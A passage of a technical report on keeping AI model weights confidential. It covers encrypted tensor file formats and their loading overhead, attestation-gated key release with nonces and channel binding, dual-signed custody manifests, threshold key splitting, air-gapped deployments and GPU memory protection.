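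Separate keys and tags also let a loader decrypt one tensor without reading the others. Changing the master key still requires re-encrypting only the data keys, but anyone who kept the old master key and the old wrapped keys can still decrypt the weights, because the data keys haven't changed.

Other file encryption uses the same pattern. IETF's *SAFE* (2026), a draft format from the main internet standards body, wraps the key to a file's contents separately for each recipient, so that several people can open the same ciphertext. A model developer could give every customer the same encrypted weights and wrap the key separately for each one.

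If one master key wraps all the data keys, anyone who obtains it can decrypt every tensor. Capability modules meant for different customers therefore need separate master keys.

### How CryptoTensors stores an encrypted model

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that works this way. It extends Safetensors, a format from the model-hosting company Hugging Face that is widely used for language models. A Safetensors file begins with a readable header that lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position in the file. The weights follow in one long block. A program can read the header and go straight to the tensor it needs, which it couldn't do if the developer had encrypted the whole file as one piece.

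CryptoTensors therefore encrypts the weights and leaves the header readable, with four additional fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Keys | Which master key and signing key the file uses, and where to find them |
| Encryption | Each encrypted tensor's wrapped data key, with the nonces and tags |
| Policy | Rules for the loader and for the key broker |
| Signature | The developer's digital signature on the header |

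To save a model, the developer's software encrypts each selected tensor with its own data key, wraps the data keys, fills in the header and signs it. The nonces and tags go in the header, and AES-GCM doesn't change the length of the data, so every tensor stays in the same place relative to the others. An ordinary Safetensors program can therefore open the encrypted file, but it loads the ciphertext as weights, and the model produces noise with no error message.

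Loading with the proper software goes as follows:

1. The loader reads the header. If the keys field is missing, it treats the file as an ordinary unencrypted model.
2. It fetches the key for checking the signature, using the location in the header, and verifies that nobody has altered the header.
3. It applies the *local policy*, which may involve collecting a device identifier or an attestation report.
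4. It obtains the master key. If a key broker holds the key, the loader sends it the header and the evidence, and the broker checks the signature and applies the *remote policy* before deciding.
5. When a program first asks for a tensor, the loader decrypts it and keeps the result in memory for later requests.

The local policy is much weaker than the broker's because it runs on the customer's machine, where a customer who has the master key can modify the loader to skip it. Only the broker can enforce a rule by withholding the key. CryptoTensors also allows the master key to come from a local file, in which case the local policy offers little protection.

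Steps 1 and 2 leave openings for an intruder who can replace the file, though not for one who wants to read the weights. The intruder could substitute an unencrypted model, and a loader that follows step 1 literally would open it without checking any signature. They could also write a new header that points to their own signing key. Applications that use the format should therefore refuse unencrypted models and accept only signing keys they already trust.

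### What the header reveals

Anyone who obtains the file can read the names and shapes of all the tensors, which reveal much of the model's architecture. For example, one tensor in Zhu and colleagues' tests has the shape 151,936 by 1,024. In a language model, a tensor like this usually has one row per vocabulary token, so its shape reveals the vocabulary size and the width of the layers. The full list also shows how many layers and parameters the model has. Revealing these details does no harm for a fine-tuned version of a public model, but developers of frontier models often keep them secret.

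The readable policy may also reveal which machines or software the developer approves, and the encryption field shows which tensors the developer thought worth protecting. If a tensor were named after a virology module, a thief would know where to concentrate, so neutral names would help a little.

Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the complete file and any analysis tool, but no keys. They also assume the key broker is trustworthy, and they leave protecting the broker and delivering the keys out of scope. This threat model covers only the thief among the four attackers described earlier. The format doesn't require protected hardware, so it doesn't keep out the host operator.

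### How much time decryption adds

Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, encrypting every tensor with AES-GCM and a 256-bit key. They loaded each model through two common programming libraries, NumPy and PyTorch, and read every tensor to make sure its data had reached memory. The table shows the average times in seconds over 20 runs.

| Model | NumPy, plain | NumPy, encrypted | PyTorch, plain | PyTorch, encrypted |
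|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 1.7B | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.09 | 5.6 |
| 4B | 5.0 | 11.7 | 0.16 | 12.3 |
| 8B | 10.5 | 24.4 | 0.40 | 24.7 |
| 14B | 18.8 | 42.7 | 0.77 | 43.4 |
| 32B | 41.4 | 95.0 | 1.6 | 95.3 |

Zhu and colleagues report that encryption increased loading time by an average of 125.5% with NumPy and 5,808.9% with PyTorch. The encrypted models took almost exactly the same time to load with either library, so the difference comes from the plain versions. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes the ordinary format as "zero-copy", meaning that a program can use the file's data where it already sits in memory. PyTorch did that in these tests, while NumPy made a copy. Encryption still adds about 94 seconds to loading the 32B model in PyTorch, but the percentage is so large mainly because loading the plain version involves almost no work.

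The unencrypted 32B model takes up about 61 GiB and loaded in 1.6 seconds, a rate of about 39 GiB per second. The test server stored its models on a 7,200 rpm hard disk. Such disks read roughly a quarter of a gigabyte per second, so reading the file from one would take more than four minutes. Even the encrypted loads were too fast for the disk, so the operating system must have kept the files in the server's 512 gigabytes of memory after an earlier read. The results therefore measure the time to decrypt and copy data already in memory, not how long a first load would take.

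Most of that work was copying. Zhu and colleagues timed each stage of loading one tensor of about 300 MiB with PyTorch:

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Copying the encrypted data | 0.185 |
| Decrypting it | 0.055 |
| Copying the result into a Python object | 0.168 |
| Total | 0.410 |

A 140-gigabyte model is about 445 times as large as this tensor. At the same speeds, decrypting it would take about 25 seconds (445 × 0.055), but the whole process would take about three minutes (445 × 0.410). A developer who wants faster loading should therefore remove the copies before looking for a faster cipher. The same method predicts 85 seconds for the 32B model, fairly close to the measured 95.

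The copies also use memory. With PyTorch, loading the encrypted 32B model took up to 181 GiB of main memory, three times as much as the plain version. With NumPy, which copies the plain version too, the increase was about 50%. These tests held all the tensors in main memory at once. When Zhu and colleagues loaded the same model through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which runs models on an accelerator, peak main memory rose only from 6.0 to 9.5 GiB.

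They also tested vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Loading the encrypted 32B model took 112 seconds instead of 8, and across the six model sizes, encryption made loading 6 to 20 times slower. Once loaded, the 32B model generated 42.9 tokens per second, compared with 43.1 for the unencrypted version. The delay hardly matters for a server that loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but it matters more for a service that starts extra servers whenever demand rises.

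Saving an encrypted model took about 60% longer on average, again mostly because of copying, but the developer does this only once per release. Encryption added 178 kilobytes of header data to the 32B model, or about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor.

A later open-source implementation, CryptoTensors (2026), changes the part that caused most of the delay. It divides each tensor into 2 MiB chunks, which several processor cores can read and decrypt at the same time. It decrypts each chunk in place, then lets PyTorch or NumPy use the result without copying it again. Zhu and colleagues' timings are therefore a poor guide to this version.

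Splitting a tensor into chunks creates a new risk of repeated nonces, because all its chunks share a data key. To give each chunk a different nonce, CryptoTensors generates 12 random bytes for each tensor, treats the last four as a number, and adds the chunk's position to it, counting from zero. If the number would overflow, the software stops with an error. A 140-gigabyte model has about 67,000 chunks, and their 16-byte tags add only about a megabyte to the header.

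### Encrypting only some of the tensors

CryptoTensors lets the developer choose which tensors to encrypt. Zhu and colleagues tested this by encrypting random selections of the 399 tensors in Qwen3-8B. Encrypting 10% of them made saving the model take about 5% longer. They suggest that a developer could encrypt only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts and still get strong confidentiality with little overhead.

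The test supports the claim about overhead but not the one about confidentiality. The encrypted tensors stay secret, but Zhu and colleagues didn't measure what an attacker could achieve without them. They cite research showing that a small share of a model's weights has a large effect on its behaviour, which suggests that removing those weights would break the model. However, repairing a broken model can take few resources, as Ahn and colleagues found when they fine-tuned their locked image generator.

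If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an attacker can also replace each encrypted tensor with the public model's matching tensor, which has the same name and shape. This produces a working model that lacks only the changes fine-tuning made to the encrypted tensors. The attacker gains nothing beyond the public model if the developer encrypted every tensor that fine-tuning changed, but gets most of the fine-tuning without decrypting anything if the developer encrypted only a random tenth of the tensors.

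Partial encryption therefore works best when the encrypted tensors provide a distinct capability, as in a GRAM module or an adapter. If the whole model is valuable, saving a minute of loading time is a weak reason to leave most of it unencrypted.

### Other ways to package the weights

The cloud company CoreWeave makes tensorizer, a tool for loading models quickly over a network. According to tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption*, it also encrypts weights in chunks of up to 2 MiB, using a different authenticated cipher, XSalsa20-Poly1305. Decryption reaches 31 GiB per second on about 26 processor cores. At that speed, decrypting a 140-gigabyte model would take a little over four seconds, and most of the decryption can happen while the file downloads.

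Tensorizer doesn't encrypt or authenticate tensor names, shapes and other metadata, and it doesn't detect whether someone has reordered the chunks of weights or cut some off. An intruder with write access could therefore damage a model without knowing the key. Tensorizer does reject unencrypted weights when the user has asked for decryption, which avoids the gap in step 1 of CryptoTensors.

*Encrypt a model*, a guide from the game engine company Unity, shows how to encrypt the whole model as a single stream, including the header that describes it. This hides the architecture, but a program can't read one tensor without decrypting what comes before it. The sample code uses AES without an authentication tag, so it wouldn't reliably detect tampering. It also leaves the developer to supply the key, which is the hard part for a game that runs on the player's own computer.

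OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models on its processors, leaves encryption to the application, which decrypts the files into a temporary block of memory and passes that to OpenVINO. An OpenVINO blog post demonstrates this with one 16-character phrase, "openvino encrypt", as both the key and the starting value for the cipher. The starting value is normally public and changes with every file, so copying this example into a product would be a serious mistake. The post presents the example as a simple illustration and warns that the method protects the model only on disk.

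### Mistakes that undo the encryption

The example commands for tensorizer write the encrypted model and its key to the same folder. This is convenient for a demonstration, but anyone who stole a backup of that folder could decrypt the model. Putting the key inside the application is hardly better, since everyone who installs the application then has it. The master key should be stored where a copy of the model's storage won't include it, which in a gate means with the broker.

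**Trusting an unsigned policy.** A thief can change an unsigned rule such as "release the key only to approved servers" to allow any computer. The AES-GCM tags on the weights detect this change only if the developer included the policy in the additional data. CryptoTensors relies on the header signature instead, and its current code leaves the additional data empty. If a loader skipped the signature check, someone could edit the policy or swap two tensors of the same shape along with their header entries. The swapped tensors would decrypt without an error but end up in the wrong places. The broker also has to check the signature, since the customer may control the loader.

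A program that decrypts weights in memory may still write them back to disk unencrypted. Many programs convert a model into a form suited to the processor and save the result so that the next start is faster, and that saved copy can contain the decrypted weights. OpenVINO's *Model Caching Overview* explains how to encrypt this cache on ordinary processors, but the developer has to supply the encryption functions, and the sample functions use base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Users can sometimes switch the cache on themselves. On Intel's community forum, a developer named Alexey reported that users of his company's software could do so by setting an environment variable or creating a folder, after which the graphics software saved the compiled model unencrypted. Developers should run the finished application and search the disk for anything it has written, including crash reports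 and memory that the operating system has moved to disk.

Signatures and tags prove that a file is genuine, but not that it is the latest version. Suppose a developer's January release allows any server at a hospital to load a model, and the March release allows only two named servers. Someone at the hospital who kept the January file can present it to the broker. The signature is still valid, so a broker that applies the policy in the file will release the key under the old rule. This is called a *rollback*, and it can also bring back a model with a fault that the developer has since fixed.

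The version number in CryptoTensors' fields doesn't prevent rollback, because it identifies the file format, not the model release. The developer can add a release number to the header, where the signature will cover it. The broker must then keep its own record of the oldest release it will accept, since rolling back the file would also roll back any limit stored in it. Giving each release new data keys and a new master key also helps, because the broker can then refuse the January key without affecting customers who have moved to the March release.

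## Checking authorisation and releasing the key

Encrypted weights are only as secure as the check that releases the master key. Some checks verify who is requesting the key, and others verify which machine will decrypt the weights and what software it is running. The developer needs the second kind to keep the host operator from copying the weights.

### What each kind of check proves

A *licence token* is a secret string or signed file that the developer gives a customer. The customer's software sends the token when it requests the key. This proves only that the sender has a copy of the token. As with a password, a copy works as well as the original, so an employee who takes the token home can use it there.

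An *account identity* is harder to pass around, especially if logging in also requires a phone or a physical security key. It also lets the developer give customers different permissions and suspend any customer's account. But a login doesn't show where the weights will be decrypted. If an engineer at a hospital logs in to fetch the key for a diagnostic model, the login is equally valid whether the key goes to the approved server or to a script on the engineer's laptop that saves the decrypted weights.

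Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, groups programs into units called pods and gives each pod a service account. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that a service handing out secrets to pods relies on Kubernetes's central management software to assign these accounts correctly. A host operator who controls that software can give an unauthorised program an account that is allowed to receive the secrets.

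A *device key* ties the weights to one piece of hardware. *Tessera* (2026), a design for small devices whose processor and accelerator share memory, uses a private key fused into the chip, which only a protected part of the chip can use. The developer uses the chip's public key to encrypt the model's key and a hash of the approved application in one package. When an application requests the model, the protected part decrypts the package and checks the application against the hash. This check is needed because a device key alone identifies the machine but not the program that receives the weights. No other chip can open the package, and the device doesn't need a network connection.

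Attestation covers the hardware and the measured software, and a remote broker can check it again at every load. Attestation doesn't identify the customer, so developers usually need to combine it with an account or a list of permitted machines.

| Check | What passing it proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Licence token or password | The sender has a copy | Who is asking, on what machine, with what software |
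| Account identity | The sender controls the account | The machine and the software |
| Device key | The request involves a particular chip | The software, unless the chip checks it too |
| Attestation | Genuine hardware started with particular software | Who owns the machine, and whether the software is safe |

### Who does what in an attested release

The IETF has a standard vocabulary for attestation called RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures). Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, include model protection among its uses. In their example, a manufacturer sells devices containing an encrypted model and wants to hide the model even from the buyers. The manufacturer's service releases the key only after a protected part of the device passes attestation. Applied to a server, their main roles are:

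| RATS role | Who or what fills it |
|---|---|
| Attester | The confidential virtual machine and its GPU, which produce the evidence |
| Endorser | The chip manufacturer, which vouches for its hardware |
| Reference value provider | Whoever supplies the measurements of approved software and firmware |
| Verifier | The service that checks the evidence |
| Relying party | The service that decides whether to release the key |

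The verifier and the relying party each have an owner who sets its policy. A key broker may do both jobs. NVIDIA's design divides them between a Key Broker Service and an Attestation Service, and the broker passes the evidence to the Attestation Service to check. Birkholz and colleagues call this the *background-check model*, because an employer similarly passes on a job applicant's details to be checked. In their *passport model*, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to the relying party. The machine can reuse the result until it expires, so the relying party may be acting on an older check.

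### One release, step by step

Suppose the hospital runs the diagnostic model on its own server, and the developer doesn't trust the hospital's system administrator with the weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of its 2026 reference architecture, divides the process into 12 steps. In the first six, the developer signs the software and encrypts the model, other parties register the expected measurements, and Kubernetes starts a pod inside a confidential virtual machine. The pod then requests the decryption key.

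The broker replies with a nonce, which the hardware must include in the evidence it signs. This blocks *replay*. Without the nonce, the administrator could record good evidence on Monday, install altered software on Tuesday, and send Monday's evidence again. Timestamps could also show that evidence is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs lack a trusted clock.

A nonce shows when the hardware signed the evidence, not when it took the measurements. A server that started three weeks ago can sign its start-up measurements today with a new nonce. If an intruder has taken over one of its programs in the meantime, those measurements will look the same.

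The processor's evidence is meant to reveal altered software. With Intel's TDX, the technology behind its confidential virtual machines, the hardware records the virtual machine's initial contents and keeps further registers for what loads afterwards. Each new component updates a register as follows:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the component)

Each value depends on the one before, so changing, removing or reordering a component changes the final value. The machine also sends a log of what it loaded. The verifier recalculates the final value from the log and checks that it matches the register, so the administrator cannot hide a component by deleting its entry.

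The GPU produces its own evidence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes checking an Intel TDX report on the virtual machine together with an NVIDIA report on the GPU. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, a unit inside the GPU appears to generate the GPU report and sign it with a key derived from identities built into the silicon. Checking this report prevents the use of a counterfeit GPU or a real one with its protection switched off. Without this check, an approved virtual machine might decrypt the weights and then copy them into GPU memory that the administrator can read.

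Two valid reports don't prove that the GPU is attached to that virtual machine, even if both contain the same nonce, because the administrator could have sent the nonce to a GPU elsewhere. The broker therefore has to rely on the measured software to collect the report from the same GPU that the software has set up an encrypted connection with.

The verifier then compares the measurements with the *reference values*, which are the measurements it expects. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a system that protects one organisation's LoRA adapter while another organisation uses it on a rented Google Cloud machine. Before one test run, an automatic update changed three entries in the log of GRUB, the program that starts the operating system. The verifier rejected the machine before the adapter's owner released the key, even though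 the processor's security status was still up to date. A verifier can't tell a routine update from sabotage by its hash, so someone must approve new reference values before each update.

Correct measurements on outdated firmware may mean little, because firmware with a known flaw can still produce correctly signed evidence. The verifier therefore needs *collateral*, signed data from the manufacturer that includes its certificates, the ones it has revoked, and the security status of each firmware version. With this data, the verifier can reject a machine with revoked or vulnerable firmware. Li and colleagues require the status "UpToDate" and withhold the key from any other machine until it has been patched and attested again. *C8s* (2026), which describes Confidential AI's modified version of Kubernetes, instead sets a minimum firmware level that rises when the manufacturer publishes a warning.

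A machine that passes all these checks may still belong to the wrong customer. Another hospital could buy the same server and install the same software, and its measurements would match. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. So the policy should also check an account, or the identities of particular machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it owns, which also gives the developer some assurance about who has physical access to them.

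### Delivering the key to the right machine

In NVIDIA's outline, the last step is to send the key over a secure channel. That channel has to end inside the environment that produced the evidence. Otherwise, the gate is vulnerable to a *relay*, in which an attacker's computer asks for the key, passes the broker's nonce to an approved server, and returns that server's evidence as its own. The broker then releases the key to the attacker, because the evidence is genuine and fresh and every measurement matches.

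*Channel binding* prevents this. Before it attests, the approved environment generates a pair of transport keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. It then puts a hash of the public key in the evidence that the hardware signs. The broker checks the public key against this hash and encrypts the master key so that only the matching private key can decrypt it. The attacker can still relay messages but can't read the master key. If the attacker substitutes a different public key, its hash won't match the signed one.

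Li and colleagues bind several other things at the same time. TDX leaves 64 bytes of its report for the software to fill, which is exactly the length of a SHA-512 hash, and they fill it with

SHA-512(protocol version, nonce, transport public key, session number, role, workload name, hash of the start-up log)

The role is either "client" or "adapter owner", because both check the machine separately before trusting it, the client to protect its prompts and the owner to protect the adapter. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) calls a similar arrangement mutual attestation. The owner sends the decryption key only if the signatures are valid, the platform is acceptable, the software is approved and the binding matches. Both parties' checks succeeded in all 144 sessions that Li and colleagues ran across 12 restarts of their smaller server.

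Some systems that combine attestation with an encrypted connection do not bind the two properly. *TEE Anchor* describes binding only the nonce as weak, because an attacker can reuse it on a second connection. Binding the server's certificate resists relay unless the certificate's private key or the hardware's signing key leaks. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) goes further by attesting a key created for the current connection, which makes a stolen longer-lived key less useful. Even when the certificate and the attestation evidence are both valid, an implementer should check that they belong to the same endpoint.

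*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a broker for computers owned by strangers. The broker releases a disk key that only the attested virtual machine can decrypt. If attestation fails, the virtual machine doesn't start and its disk stays encrypted.

### When several programs share one measurement

Channel binding identifies the environment, but an environment can contain more than one program. Confidential AI ran into this problem with C8s, which usually puts a whole Kubernetes server inside one confidential virtual machine. The hardware measures the virtual machine when it starts, before anyone knows which pods will run there. Two pods running different software therefore have the same hardware evidence, and a broker that checked only this evidence would give either pod the other's keys.

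C8s adds a measurement of each pod. A program inside the protected server compares the pod's software with a signed list and blocks anything that isn't on it from starting. A second program then combines the server's hardware report with the pod's hash and public key, and signs the result. Confidential AI's policy also covers the options used to start the software, because an option might turn on a debugging mode. The same program started with different options doesn't get the key.

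NVIDIA's container design gives each pod its own virtual machine, which keeps other customers' software outside the boundary. C8s can also work this way. The boundary must still include everything that handles readable weights, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* states. For example, a separate monitoring program that receives copies of the model's tensors would need to be inside the boundary and measured.

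### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is a file that accompanies the model and sets the conditions for releasing the key. It identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements of the serving software, and specifies the hardware evidence the broker must receive. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE describes the format and a small example of a broker using it.

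A policy is valid only if both the *builder*, which develops the model, and the *custodian*, which runs the key-release service, sign it. If the custodian wants to allow a new version of the serving software, the builder has to sign a manifest that includes that version's measurement.

A thief could write a manifest approving their own software and sign it with two keys of their own, so valid signatures are not enough. The broker has to know in advance which manifest to use. In Siddique's example, it does this by storing the identity of the approved manifest, which is called *pinning*. Pinning also prevents the rollback described earlier, as long as nobody can restore the old pin.

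The example creates a manifest, signs it with both keys, verifies the signatures and pins it. It then makes two requests for a key:

| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Fresh | Fresh |
| Pinned manifest | Original | Original |
| Reported measurement | On the approved list | Not on the list |
| Key released | True | False |
| Reason for refusal | None | "measurement not in accepted_measurements" |

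The second measurement represents a modified version of the serving software. The change could save the weights to disk, or it could fix a security hole. The broker rejects the software in either case because it only checks whether the measurement is on the list. To allow the fixed version, the builder and custodian would have to sign a new manifest, and the broker's operator would have to pin it.

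This example tests only the decision, using synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and loads no model. It also leaves out channel binding, which the specification includes. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. That is better evidence that the design works on real hardware, but it comes from the company promoting the standard.

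The specification hasn't reached version 1.0. It requires a running model's permission to be renewed regularly, and it can connect a manifest to OpenSSF Model Signing, a separate scheme that proves who published a model. Most of its release rules could equally go into the header of a CryptoTensors file. The specification's main contribution is to define who must agree to the rules and how the broker recognises the agreed version.

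### An approved measurement does not make software safe

A measurement only identifies software, so someone still has to read that software and decide whether it should get the key. Siddique points out that an approved application that can export weights can still do so after it passes attestation. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against vulnerable serving software or a malicious image supplied by the model provider.

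Before approving a measurement, the developer should therefore look for every route by which readable weights or keys could leave the environment. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies an image with no remote login, no command for running other programs inside the container, and no administrator's command line. Li and colleagues also disable crash dumps, debugging tools and the swapping of memory to disk. They keep their diagnostic options in separate test images with different measurements, so nobody can turn them on in the approved version.

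Reviewing source code doesn't help much if the approved program came from different code. A *reproducible build* lets several people compile the same source and get identical files, so they can check that the hash on the approved list belongs to the code they reviewed. C8s uses an attested build system, in which protected hardware provides evidence of how the program was built from its source. NVIDIA suggests source review, outside audits or reproducible builds for sensitive deployments, but says the parties usually don't need unrestricted access to each other's code.

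These reviews take time, and serving software changes often. Keeping the trusted part small, as in Anthropic's separate loader, helps because updates to the rest of the system then don't require a new review of the program that receives the key. If a developer automatically approves each new version, the check confirms only that the software is current, which is a much weaker guarantee than a review provides.

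### Who can change the policy

Attestation can't stop the insider described earlier, who adds a measurement to the approved list. Birkholz and colleagues warn more broadly that attestation fails if an attacker can change the policies, reference values or manufacturers' endorsements. The developer has to address this risk by dividing authority over the broker.

NVIDIA's trust model gives the *key-release authority* ownership of the reference values and doesn't trust the platform operator with keys or readable weights. Yet in NVIDIA's release flow, the operator helps to register the reference values. If the operator could register any value without approval, it could approve its own software and obtain the key. The operator may well be the only party that knows which firmware the servers have, so it has to supply some of the values. The developer or the key-release authority should approve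 those values before they take effect.

The Weight Custody Manifest requires two signatures on each policy, which stops one dishonest employee from issuing a new policy alone. It doesn't stop an administrator who can change the pinned manifest, replace the broker's software or read the master key from the broker's memory, so those actions also need a second person's approval.

Another approach is to divide the key itself. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a *threshold scheme* in which several services each hold a share of a key, and any sufficiently large group of them can rebuild it. EigenAI uses this for the key that protects users' requests and answers, but the same method would work for a model's master key. In the best-known version, Shamir's secret sharing, the secret is a point on a curve. With a threshold of two the curve is a straight line:

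y = 7 + 3x

Suppose the secret is 7, the value of y at x = 0 on the line y = 3x + 7. Three holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Someone who knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1 can't find the secret, because a line through that point can have any value at x = 0. Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the secret. To require more than two holders, they use curves that take more points to determine.

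In EigenAI, each service releases its share of the key only to an environment that passes attestation, and that environment reconstructs the key in its own memory. An insider at one service therefore can't decrypt anything alone. But if all the services copy their approved measurements from one list, whoever controls that list can still get every share. Unless the services approve policy changes independently, splitting the key protects only against theft from a single service.

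A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores and uses keys without letting an administrator read them. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* leaves the key vault out of its open-source software because that component needs a hardware-backed product. An HSM protects the master key from someone who copies the broker's disk. But it can't check whether the policy is legitimate, so it will encrypt the key for an insider's machine if the broker instructs it to.

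The safest way to release the key is for the HSM to encrypt it directly to the transport key in the evidence, so that the broker never has a readable copy. According to *C8s*, many cloud key services can't do this and can only send a key to a client they have authenticated. In that case, C8s runs its own release service inside a confidential virtual machine. The key owner's service checks the virtual machine's attestation and sends the key to the release service, which forwards it to the approved pod without storing it. The key is briefly readable in the release service's protected memory, but the owner keeps the key in their own system and can refuse to release it.

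In Li and colleagues' design, the adapter's owner checks the evidence and sends the key directly, without a third-party broker. This removes the risk of a malicious administrator at the broker, but the owner's own staff are still a risk. The owner also has to run a service that is available whenever a customer's machine restarts.

Audit logs can reveal misuse that the other controls miss. NVIDIA's configuration template sends the broker's attestation records to a security monitoring system and leaves out users' prompts and answers. The developer should receive its own copy of these records, because the template lists the platform operator, one of the parties the authorisation check is meant to keep out, among the owners of that connection. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* also puts the policy, reference values, HSM settings and audit connection under the same owners, but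 whoever can change the policy shouldn't be able to delete the record of the change.

An insider's release looks valid, so the log also has to record policy changes. Someone outside the key-release team should compare each newly approved measurement with the software review that justified it. Even a prompt alarm may come too late, because an attacker can copy the weights within minutes of receiving the key.

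### Sites with no outside connection

Some military and industrial customers keep their systems *air-gapped*, or disconnected from outside networks. Their servers can't contact the developer's broker, so the site needs a local one. The conclusion of NVIDIA's reference architecture describes the model provider as controlling both the encrypted model and its keys. But at an air-gapped site, the ciphertext, the master key and the service that authorises decryption are all in the customer's building.

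With a local broker, the developer mainly gives up the chance to refuse a release. An online broker can refuse the next request if the customer stops paying or someone discovers a flaw in the approved software, but a local broker keeps applying its last policy until someone brings a new one. The developer also can't watch the logs as releases happen, and has to rely on the customer to hand them over later.

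The site also needs local copies of the manufacturers' data. The edition of NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* for confidential virtual machines advises air-gapped customers to store the GPU's reference measurements in advance, because the verifier needs them during attestation. These copies go out of date, so if Intel revokes a firmware version after the site's last update, the broker will keep accepting that firmware. NVIDIA's configuration template limits this problem by requiring the gate to refuse expired data, but the model may then fail to load if an update arrives late.

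Expiry dates depend on a trustworthy clock, but the customer may control the broker's clock and could set it back to make old data appear current. A nonce still blocks replayed evidence because it doesn't depend on the time, but it can't show whether a revocation list is the latest one. The customer could also restore a backup of the broker from before a policy update, bringing back the old approved list and the old record of which model releases to refuse. To prevent both, the developer could keep the policy's version number in an HSM that only allows it to increase, and use the HSM's clock if it has one.

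The local broker can run in a confidential virtual machine. Before handing over the master key, the developer would check the broker's attestation and confirm that it accepts only policies the developer has signed. The HSM could also require credentials from both the customer and the developer for any change to its settings. These measures make it harder for the site's administrator to approve their own software, but the customer still has the equipment for as long as they want to study it, which gives them the physical access that some attacks on protected hardware require.

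For a few machines, the developer could skip the broker and encrypt the key separately to each chip, as Tessera does. A local administrator then has no approved list to change. But each machine can open the model indefinitely unless its own software enforces a limit, and replacing a broken chip requires another encrypted key from the developer.

In either arrangement, the developer should give the site its own master key and use new data keys for each model release, so that the local broker can't unlock a later version the customer isn't authorised to use. A developer who still considers the risk too high could send an older model or leave out capability modules the site doesn't need.

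## Loading the model, renewing access and withdrawing it

After the broker releases the master key, the server decrypts the weights file, then encrypts the weights again with a different key to send them to the GPU, which decrypts them. The model can then run without the master key, so a developer who wants to withdraw access has to do more than refuse the next request for the key.

### From the file to the GPU

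The loading program runs inside the confidential virtual machine. In NVIDIA's container design, a component there receives the key and passes it to the application, which decrypts the model in main memory. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the processor keeps this memory encrypted, so an administrator who copies it gets only ciphertext.

The GPU can't read this memory either. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how data crosses the gap:

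1. When the virtual machine starts, its GPU driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a session key.
2. The driver encrypts part of the model with the session key, using AES-GCM, and places the ciphertext in a *bounce buffer*, an area of shared memory that the host can also read.
3. The GPU copies the ciphertext into its protected memory, checks the tag and decrypts it.

The driver repeats the last two steps until the whole model has arrived. Both ends count the messages and derive each nonce from the count, so the GPU rejects a message that someone has recorded and sent again.

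The driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked as ready, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). Attestation software normally marks it, but users can also do so by hand, so the mark doesn't prove that anyone checked the GPU.

Readable weights may stay in main memory after the GPU has its copy. The CryptoTensors loader, for example, keeps each decrypted tensor for later requests. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* also lets the application save weights to encrypted storage inside the virtual machine if the policy allows it. If the key to that storage survives a restart, the server could reload the model without contacting the broker. A developer who may want to withdraw access should forbid such storage or give it a new key at every start.

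### Which memory is encrypted

Protected GPU memory is either *encrypted*, meaning the chips hold ciphertext, or *access-controlled*, meaning they hold readable weights but the hardware blocks attempts to read them from outside.

In confidential mode, Hopper GPUs such as the H100 protect loaded weights by blocking the processor and other GPUs from the memory that holds them. The GPU itself can use this memory at full speed. This access control stops a host administrator's software from reading the weights, but anyone who bypassed it would find them in plaintext.

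In the newer Blackwell generation, memory encryption varies by model. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic to its external memory. The notes don't mention this for the B200, the Blackwell GPU used in large AI servers.

Other documents are less clear about whether weights are encrypted in GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential AI, says in its introduction that they are. But its list of what the hardware encrypts includes only data and commands sent to the GPU, data the GPU returns, and traffic between GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for encrypting GPU memory but describe encryption only for data entering or leaving the GPU. Developers should assume that an H100 or B200 holds readable weights unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise.

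| Hardware | GPU memory | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One Hopper GPU | Access-controlled | None |
| Eight Hopper GPUs | Access-controlled | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Access-controlled, no clear statement of encryption | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | None, one GPU per virtual machine |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protected, method not stated | Encrypted, for 72 GPUs |

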